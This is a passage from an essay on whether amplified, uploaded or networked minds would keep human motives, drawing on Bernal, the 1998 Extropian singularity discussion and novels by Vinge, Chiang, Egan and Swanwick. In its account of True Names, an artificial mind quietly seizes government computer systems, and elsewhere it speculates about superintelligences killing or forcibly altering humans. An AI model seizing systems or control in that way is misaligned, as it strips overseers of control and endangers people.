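- The fear of death would weaken in linked minds, because a dying member's memories and feelings would pass almost completely to the others. Sexual instincts would be "unrecognizably changed", with part of their energy going into research and much more into art.
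- Competition between linked individuals would fade as the links impaired the ego. But the linked groups might come into conflict with one another, and Bernal thought the distances of space made this more likely than a single merged intelligence.
- Feelings would come under conscious control, so that people could call up whichever one suited the task in hand. He thought this would be very dangerous for humans as they are, since most would probably choose permanent ecstasy.
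- Among cultural values, the wish to understand the universe would grow, and the people of the future would probably have discovered that happiness isn't the purpose of life.

Beyond this he declined to guess, and wrote that the psychology of a completely mechanized being "must remain a mystery".

In this account, people pursue what they want, the pursuit changes them, and then they want something else, though none of them sets out to stop being human. Bernal mostly welcomed this, and he shared Vinge's dislike of repetition. In his chapter on desire, he wrote that a healthy humanity would never be content with "repeating itself in circles" like the immortals in George Bernard Shaw's play *Back to Methuselah*. But he admitted that imagining the bodily changes had filled him with distaste. He thought most people would feel the same, and that a society frightened by its machines might turn against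 them altogether.

Bernal thought humanity might split in two. One part would lead a full human life on Earth, and the other, perhaps a tenth of the population, would go "groping unsteadily beyond it". The second group would be scientists and people who thought like them. He gave his whole scheme, or something like it, about an even chance of happening.

Bernal thought that each person's unconscious emotional identification with the group held humanity together. He called it a "terrific force" and thought humanity couldn't split while individual scientists still felt it. But he warned that their curiosity might prove stronger than their humanity. Both motives are human, and a mechanized scientist would inherit both. Keeping human motives doesn't determine which will be stronger when they conflict, and over a thousand-year life a scientist could gradually neglect old friends to work on new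 problems.

### What an ant can predict about people

Even if growing minds became too strange for us to recognise, we might still be able to predict some of what they did. The Extropians argued about this in September 1998. According to *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and anyone could then join two weeks of discussion on the Extropians' list.

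Hal Finney (1998) answered the analogy between humans and insects partly by pointing out that insects may not understand anything at all, so we can infer little about ourselves from their failure to understand humans. Insects do have a model of the world, and he thought the fair test was whether it predicts humans in the model's own terms. The butterfly in his example copes with people by avoiding all large animals. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have done even better and thrive among people. By analogy, Finney thought humans might predict some simple things about posthumans, perhaps using Hanson's arguments from selection.

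Finney's examples are all species that survived. They leave out animals like the dodo, which had no fear of sailors and died out. The survivors' good reactions evolved through many deaths over many generations, whereas ordinary people might get only one chance with posthumans. A butterfly can also predict only the kinds of threat its ancestors met, so one that avoids large animals has no defence against a farmer who ploughs up its meadow.

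Other members disagreed about how far the analogy should go. In July, Eugene Leitl had argued that insects perceive and represent infinitely more than viroids, which are tiny infectious pieces of genetic material. He thought it presumptuous to assume that similar increases couldn't put other minds as far beyond ours. When somebody claimed that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy, Hanson answered that there is a vast range between a toy and something incomprehensible.

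Vinge narrowed his claim to progress becoming "qualitatively less understandable", and Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, found it hard to object much to that.

In one of the posts in Hanson's selection from the discussion, Michael Lorrey argued that people who grow more intelligent can also see further, so they will always regard themselves as human and the superhuman as something still to come. This may comfort those who are growing. Lorrey promised everyone else "niches and reservations", which is not reassuring given what happened to the people for whom governments created reservations. Vinge replied that Lorrey's picture assumed that one identity would persist throughout. He found it hard to see "us" simply moving on to better things when he imagined computer processes that constantly form, split and dissolve, some of them with human ability.

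### Corporations as superhuman minds

Damien Sullivan thought superhuman minds already existed in the form of companies. He pointed out that no single person can fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, but companies produce them. A chief executive is an ordinary human who makes decisions based on far more thinking than one brain could do. Sullivan compared the market to an ocean of minds that companies form from and dissolve back into when their work is done.

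He asked what would change if engineers linked people's brains directly, and answered "Everything and not very much". Individuals might lose what it means to be human, while organisations would go on much as before. He imagined human beings dissolving into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist noticed only a modest rise in output. The idea of linked brains led him to one of the few claims about motives in the selected posts, that linked people might be more reliable and honest because they would have "less individual self-interest".

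Corporations are poor evidence that a mind made of humans will behave like a human. Every manager in a firm may love children, and the firm may still sell cigarettes to teenagers. But its employees can refuse an order, go on strike or talk to a journalist, because each of them has a conscience and a life outside the firm. Dissolving them into Sullivan's soup would remove their selfish reasons for cheating the group, though the extra honesty he expected would help the other members most. Dissolving them might also remove anyone who could object to what the group was doing.

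Vinge's replies contain a more hopeful version of the same picture. He came to think that the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human being. It would sit at the top of an enormously complicated society of unconscious processes and experience their work as extraordinarily good intuition. If that part had started out as a person, it might still have a person's motives, and we might even enjoy its company. But a chief executive usually chooses among options that other people have prepared, and the self-aware part might be in the same position. Its kindness would make little difference if the processes beneath it never produced a kind option.

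### Unrecognizable minds and hostile ones

A mind can become completely strange to us without wishing us harm. The day after Finney's post, Yudkowsky wrote that the future of humanity depends on whether superintelligences still need efficiency or atoms, whether they consider humans valuable, and, if they do, whether they would upgrade us by force.

Yudkowsky thought that if such minds needed atoms and didn't value us, we would die. If they needed nothing and didn't value us, they might leave us alone, but he thought they would more likely give us all the capacity we wanted. If they valued us and were willing to use force, we would become posthuman whether we liked it or not. None of these outcomes involves hatred, and in the last one, minds that value humans end humanity. Yudkowsky said he saw excellent arguments on both sides of whether they would need anything, whether they would value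 us, and whether they would use force, and that the arguments changed every month.

Bernal gave two endings for the same mechanized people. Their psychology is equally strange in both, and the outcome depends on whether they have somewhere else to live. If the Earth had no room for both groups, the better organised one would reduce the numbers of the other "in self-defense" until it was no longer a serious inconvenience. If the mechanized people had moved into space, they would leave the Earth to the old humanity, whom they would regard with "a curious reverence". They might run the Earth as a zoo, managed so well that the inhabitants never noticed.

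Vinge also thought it might matter a great deal where the new minds wanted to live. Michael Nielsen had compared humans and superhumans to bacteria and humans, which share a planet without either dominating the other. Vinge found this plausible, and suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster. But he added that there might be "second and third rate superhumans" stuck in our part of the universe. These would probably be easier for us to recognise, and they would be worse neighbours if they still wanted the same land and energy as we did.

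Mitchell Porter ended the selected posts with a joke, announcing that he had discovered what would happen at the singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin. According to his coin flips, a superintelligence would be incomprehensible to humans and would not uplift them. He wrote that it "remains uncertain" whether it would leave them entirely alone.

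## What did fiction of the period show happening to such minds?

Vinge came to the idea of the singularity partly because he had trouble writing a short story. He wanted to write about the first human with a direct link to a computer, but couldn't work out what such a person would do. Other novelists wrote about people who were copied into computers, edited their own feelings, or merged by the billion. Fiction can follow one mind through such a change step by step, so a reader can ask at each stage what it still wants.

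In his 2005 talk, Vinge sorted some stories by their route to superhuman intelligence.

| Route | Fiction Vinge listed |
|---|---|
| AI research succeeds | Hannes Alfvén, *The End of Man?* |
| The internet comes to life | Bruce Sterling, "Maneki Neko" |
| Networks of very many small devices | Karl Schroeder, *Ventus*; Vinge, "Fast Times at Fairmont High" |
| Amplification through computer interfaces | Poul Anderson, "Kings Who Die"; Vinge, "Bookworm, Run!" |
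| Amplification through biology | Vinge, "Fast Times at Fairmont High" and "Win a Nobel Prize!" |

Half of the eight entries are Vinge's own. The routes do not include uploading, although several novels of the 1990s are about it. They also cover only how a mind became superhuman, not what it wants, so grouping stories by what somebody does to the mind is more useful for questions about motives.

### A chimpanzee who knows every secret

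Vinge began writing "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, during his last year of high school, and the magazine *Analog* published it in 1966. *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* reprints it with his later notes. In the story, scientists in an underground base in Michigan have linked the brain of a chimpanzee, Norman Simmons, to a powerful computer. Norman copies everything in the US government's files through a connection that nobody remembered to cut. He then realises that the penalty for unauthorised use of top-secret material is death, so he packs his favourite books and runs for Canada.

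Norman is now extremely clever, but he has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old. He is curious, lazy and terrified of punishment, and he took the files largely because it was easier than studying. He gets his plans from adventure stories, so when soldiers surround him, he decides to pose as a double agent because that works for the heroes. The lead scientist, William Dunbar, is sure that Norman would never sell secrets, because he has a child's loyalty and is less able than an adult to make excuses for betraying it.

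Dunbar may be right about Norman's loyalty, but Norman is still dangerous. He knows things that could kill almost everyone on Earth if the wrong people learned them, and out of fear he goes straight to two Soviet spies.

Norman's mind also depends on signals between his brain and the computer. Beyond about fifteen miles, the delay is too long for him to think coherently. As he runs along a pier, he loses his plans, then his understanding of why he is in danger, until he wants only to get away. His fear outlasts everything the computer gave him, which fits Vinge's later image of old drives as a kernel beneath the new parts.

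The soldiers fire a gas that removes people's power to resist suggestion, and the spies immediately obey when Norman tells them to lift him through a trapdoor. Norman has been exposed too, but he keeps some initiative because the gas affects only the part of him that is physically present. Some of his motivation, as well as his memory, therefore seems to be in the computer. If so, somebody could change his motives by reprogramming the computer, without touching his brain.

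The general in charge, Alvin Pederson, wants to suppress the invention. He asks Dunbar whom he would "give godhood to first", and warns that even slight instability in that person could lead to the death or domestication of the human race. Then he hears that the Soviets have linked a dog to a computer and that one of their leaders intends to go next. Competitiveness between people who have not yet been amplified leads Pederson to decide that his own side must be first to link a human.

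### Two hackers who could have ruled

Fifteen years later, Vinge wrote about two briefly amplified humans in *True Names*. Roger Pollack is a novelist who breaks into computer networks under the name Mr. Slippery. Government agents identify him and force him to hunt the Mailman, an unknown intruder who has been quietly taking over official systems. Pollack and another hacker, Erythrina, start with the access the government gives them, then seize more and more of the world's computers.

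The amount of data nearly overwhelms them. They cope by having the computers process it first, as parts of the brain do with input from the senses. Soon Pollack can follow every aircraft and every cheque in North America, and his old self feels like "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become".

Pollack is still afraid of dying, because his body is in a bungalow in California and the army is trying to destroy it. He makes the army's helicopters drop their weapons in an empty stretch of the Pacific and sends a squad of soldiers round in circles. He thinks of his attackers as puppies he must stop without hurting, which is considerate, but already in the way that people are considerate to animals. His care doesn't prevent a disaster. While he and Erythrina fight a program that the Mailman left on guard, communications fail across the world, thousands of aircraft circle over airports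 with limited fuel, and the economy slides towards a depression.

After they win, Erythrina observes that they could rule. She has already run simulations and found that they would have to destroy at least four and perhaps six major cities, then set up a secret police. They agree that they would be worse than the government and start giving up their powers. On the way down, Pollack notices that Erythrina is lagging behind, suspects that she means to rule alone, and tries to attack her, but is already too weak. She follows him down anyway, and their friendship has survived along with his capacity for suspicion.

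*True Names* is the most encouraging of these stories for anyone who hopes that amplified people would stay decent. Virginia, the agent who controls Pollack, grew up believing that power corrupts individuals, and she finds it hard to accept that someone refused to rule the world. But one character estimates that the heart of the battle lasted about a thousand seconds, or seventeen minutes, which is too short for anyone to get used to godlike power. The refusal also tells us much less about character because taking over would have meant destroying cities.

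Afterwards, the government doesn't rely on the two hackers' good character. Virginia tells Pollack that she can tolerate his existence only because there are two of them, and one can always be used as a weapon against the other. Pollack feels like a husk of what he was, and according to SciFi Mind, both hackers feel permanently changed. A person who has given power back might spend years wanting it again, and Vinge's 17-minute test is too short to show how that would end.

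At the end, Pollack learns that Erythrina is an old woman who is gradually moving her mind into the network so that it will outlive her body. The Mailman was an artificial mind left over from government research on computer security, and it answered slowly because it could only think slowly. Vinge cites *True Names* in his 1993 paper when he mentions the possibility of a mind like this. He also suggests in the paper that a mind built from scratch might be more benign than an amplified human, but in the story the humans show restraint and the built mind tries to take control.

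### Two amplified men with different aims

In Ted Chiang's "Understand" (1991), nobody can force the amplified men to give up what they have gained. Leon Greco, a designer, nearly drowns, and doctors repair his brain with a drug called hormone K, which also makes him far more intelligent. According to *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand*, the worse the brain damage, the more the drug enhances the patient. Leon later gives himself a fourth injection, which causes violent convulsions that leave him with bruises, a bloody tongue and a throat raw from screaming.

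Hormone K changes Leon's mind itself, whereas Hanson's cyborgs have new parts around an unaltered mind, so there is less reason to expect Leon's motives to stay the same. *Dissecting the Neuroscience Behind Ted Chiang's Understand* objects to Chiang's explanation of how the hormone produces such intelligence, which involves a large increase in synapses. If the hormone did work this way, new synapses throughout the brain would presumably affect what Leon feels as well as how fast he reasons.

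Leon comes to love patterns and wants to see how everything fits together. He cares about other people mainly when they can help him or get in his way. He then hears from Reynolds, who has had the same treatment and wants to use his intelligence to save the world. SuperSummary describes Leon as arrogant and selfish, and Reynolds as his opposite. That is broadly fair, though Leon's selfishness is unusual in that he wants money and influence mostly so that he can go on thinking.

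Leon and Reynolds don't hate each other. Each has finally met somebody who can follow his thoughts, but neither can accept the other's plans, and they fight by trying to damage each other's minds. Reynolds wins by speaking a word that destroys Leon once he understands it.

In this story, Reynolds is the one who cares about humanity, and that is why he kills Leon, the only person who could have stopped him. Advocates of uploading hoped that superhuman minds would keep exactly this motive. Leon narrates the story and dies at the end, so readers never find out how well Reynolds looks after everybody else.

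Chiang's plot depends on the assumption that two such minds can neither trust nor ignore each other. If they could have inspected each other's intentions and bound themselves by a promise, as Bostrom thought advanced minds might, Leon could have kept pursuing his patterns and Reynolds his project. Whether the men can make a deal affects the ending more than whether they have kept their human motives.

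### Copies who can't leave

Unlike amplification, which gives a character more power, copying in fiction often takes power away. In Platt's *The Silicon Man*, which Hanson cited in his essay on uploads, FBI agent James Bayley gets too close to a secret project. The scientists silence him by copying his mind into a computer and destroying his body. He is still the same husband and father, but other people control the machine that produces everything he sees and touches.

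Bayley's human motives protect nobody here and make his captivity worse. A mind that no longer cared about its family or its freedom might not object to being confined. The scientists also have ordinary motives, including the wish not to die, which leads them to want the technology for themselves. Whether a copy is dangerous or helpless seems to depend, at least at first, on who controls the hardware.

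At the start of Greg Egan's *Permutation City* (1994), Paul Durham has made an upload of himself, which Egan calls a Copy, to use in experiments. The Copy wakes up, understands what he is, and looks for the option to end the simulation, but Durham has disabled it.

Durham knew that a Copy might want to stop, since earlier ones had done so. This Copy remembers planning the experiment and shares Durham's curiosity and stubbornness, but he wants to get out, and Durham wants him to stay. Their motives were the same at the moment of copying, but each man now applies them to himself. Because each wants to live well, Durham carries on with the experiment and the Copy resists it.

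In the opening of Egan's *Permutation City*, Durham doesn't treat his own Copy kindly, though he is better placed than anybody to know what the Copy feels. This is awkward for anyone who expects a copied person to be loyal to the people he left behind. The scene shows that similarity between two minds isn't enough to make one kind to the other, though it doesn't show that most people would behave as Durham does.

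### Replacing one's own passions

Vinge compared a mind that never grows to a tape loop, and cited Larry Niven's story "The Ethics of Madness" (1967) as an example. In it, one man pursues another through space for thousands of years, seeking revenge. The pursuer's very human motive stays almost unchanged, long after revenge could benefit anyone.

Egan did the opposite in *Permutation City* with Peer, a Copy who has cut his ties with the outside world and set up a program that replaces his ruling passion at random intervals. Late in the novel, he is making table legs on a lathe. He has made more than 160,000 and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Before that he was devoted to mathematics, and before that he wrote hundreds of comic operas. He also spent 67 years studying the human brain. Each pursuit made him completely happy while it lasted.

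Peer can still become absorbed in something, as humans do, but what he loves no longer has the usual connection to the rest of his life. A carpenter may love wood because her father did, or because she likes to see people eat at her tables, but Peer loves table legs because a program selected them. His interest in other people was also a phase that ended.

Peer approved of this arrangement before it started, but he endorsed only the general policy, so it may not pass More's test of change according to a person's own values. Somebody who drifts through a long series of endorsed steps can consider each one, while Peer's program makes the choices for him and then makes him approve of them. He would presumably have found a passion for cruelty just as satisfying as the lathe. He is harmless because of what the program offers him, and because he has all the computing power he needs and no reason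 to take any from others. If he had to earn a living, the competition Moravec described would soon force him to stop making table legs.

Another Copy in the novel, a banker called Thomas Riemann, killed a woman when he was young. He carries his guilt into life as a Copy, although software could relieve him of it. Thomas and Peer have much the same technology but use it very differently, because they began with different ideas about what they owed their former selves. So access to self-editing doesn't determine how much of a person will survive.

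In *Diaspora* (1997), Egan imagined a technology for keeping values steady. Most people in the novel are software and live in communities called polises. A citizen can run an "outlook", a program that watches the mind and adjusts it to maintain a chosen set of values and tastes. Some of the available values and tastes are very old, such as pleasure in rhythm, novelty, gossip, companionship and compassion.

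An outlook might have kept Nora, the uploaded doctor, from losing her sympathy for strangers, but it could equally preserve contempt. A citizen also has to choose an outlook without knowing the future, and once it is running, it may correct any doubts the citizen has about it.

One of the kindest acts in *Diaspora* comes from Yatima, a mind that a polis grew from a software template rather than copied from a human. When astronomers find that a gamma-ray burst is about to hit the Earth, Yatima and a friend borrow robot bodies and go to warn the people who still live there in the flesh. They offer to upload anyone who wants to be saved, but many suspect a trick and refuse.

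The people on Earth have good reason to be careful, since a hostile mind might make the same offer, but many die because of their caution. Finney's butterfly survives by avoiding every large animal, but that rule fails when one of them has come to help. Yatima's compassion comes from human culture and from a template with human ancestors, so Egan hasn't shown that kindness would arise in just any artificial mind. He imagines that it could be passed on without copying a brain.

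Egan also put a group called the bridgers on this future Earth, where people have altered themselves in so many ways that some groups can no longer talk to one another. The bridgers make themselves into a chain, each similar enough to the next to be understood but different enough to span part of the gap between groups. A person at one end might not understand a person at the other, but messages and perhaps sympathy could still pass along the chain, provided enough people agreed to stay in the middle.

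### Losing oneself in a network

In Swanwick's *Vacuum Flowers* (1987), the novel that Vinge cited as a nightmare, the people of Earth have become the Comprise, a single mind with billions of bodies. It can talk through any of them, but none has a separate life. People elsewhere in the solar system remain individuals and fear the Comprise.

This is a nightmare even if nobody has deleted the members' hunger or fear. Their bodies still have to eat and avoid injury, but the members are no longer separate people to whom those things matter, so a member can't prefer her own child or refuse to take part. Some human motives, including the wish to grow, may survive in the group as a whole.

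Swanwick's independent humans aren't entirely secure in their own motives either, since they can buy and install personalities. His heroine, Rebel Elizabeth Mudlark, is the recorded personality of a dead woman in someone else's body, and the other person's memories begin to come back. A corporation wants Rebel because her personality resists being overwritten. Because the story follows her, the loss of a self is frightening in a way it could not be from inside the Comprise, where nobody is left to mourn it.

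Sterling's "Maneki Neko" (1998), from Vinge's list, is much gentler. A network asks people to do small favours for strangers, such as buying an extra coffee and giving it to a man on a bench, and arranges for other strangers to do them favours. The members keep their families, jobs and tastes. They hardly notice that they belong to anything larger, and most seem better off.

An American official who threatens the network instead suffers small misfortunes everywhere she goes, because strangers who could make her life easier are making it difficult. Each of them may be doing only one trivial thing without knowing why. Sterling's network therefore uses human kindness against someone while leaving it intact, and anyone who asked the members about their motives would find nothing wrong with them.

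The main difference between Swanwick's and Sterling's networks is that Swanwick's Comprise joins people's thoughts, while Sterling's network only coordinates their errands. If Sterling's version is possible, a network might become superhuman without its members losing their individuality. The two stories can't show which kind people would build, or whether the second would gradually turn into the first.

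### Which minds can a novelist write about?

Vinge had planned "Bookworm, Run!" as a story about a man. His younger sister told him the plot sounded dull except for the part about the chimpanzee, so he wrote that part first. He later tried something similar with a superhuman character and sent it to John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*. Campbell's rejection began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

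Vinge's lesson from this, also reproduced by Barnes & Noble, was that writers should keep superhumans offstage, or show them while they are children or in disguise. He added that an old television comedy had found another solution, making the superhuman senile.

All these methods make the character easier to understand by limiting how much of it is superhuman. A child has simple wants, and someone in disguise has to act like the neighbours. Norman, for example, is supposed to be a chimpanzee, but he wears Bermuda shorts, reads Isaac Asimov and imagines that he is Tarzan. His story shows how a mind might behave if amplification preserved its motives. It can't be evidence that amplification does preserve them, in a chimpanzee or anything else, because Vinge gave Norman the motives of a bookish boy.

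Fiction is a biased guide to what amplified people would want, because novelists need characters whom readers can follow. If nine out of ten amplified people came to want things no reader could care about, novelists would still write mostly about the tenth. A critic who counted the characters with recognisable motives would then conclude that human motives nearly always survive. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Intelligence* observes that surprisingly little science fiction gives a good idea of what a superior intelligence would feel like.

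Some writers respond by making the superhuman impossible to understand. Broderick (2012) compared what might lie beyond the singularity to the angels in Rainer Maria Rilke's poetry, whose beauty is inseparable from terror and whose embrace would kill us. The image conveys how small a human might feel, but nobody could use it to predict whether such a being would keep a promise.

The need for an exciting plot also biases fiction towards disaster. In his 2005 talk, Vinge observed that abrupt, uncontrolled transitions make for "lots of fun stories" but that few people would want to be in them. A novel in which careful people amplify themselves slowly and stay on good terms with their neighbours would be hard to sell. The number of fictional disasters is therefore weak evidence about the risk of real ones, and happy endings are no better as evidence.

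Readers can learn more from a story by changing one of its assumptions and asking whether the ending would still follow. If Norman's teachers had assured him that they wouldn't hurt him, he would probably have stayed in his room, and Pederson would have had far less to fear from him that day. The larger danger, the arms race with the Soviets, would have gone ahead anyway, so it doesn't depend on Norman's childish motives as the chase does. A fiction writer has to make choices like these explicit enough for the plot to work, but someone writing an essay about "human motives" can leave them vague.

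Agreement between the novels and the forecasts also deserves less weight than it might seem to, because Hanson had read Platt, and Vinge wrote both stories and forecasts. In 1993 Vinge described an "opaque wall" that science-fiction writers felt across the future, and he treated it as an early sign that the singularity was coming. But a writer may be unable to imagine something for other reasons, such as the difficulty of writing a convincing character who is much cleverer than oneself.
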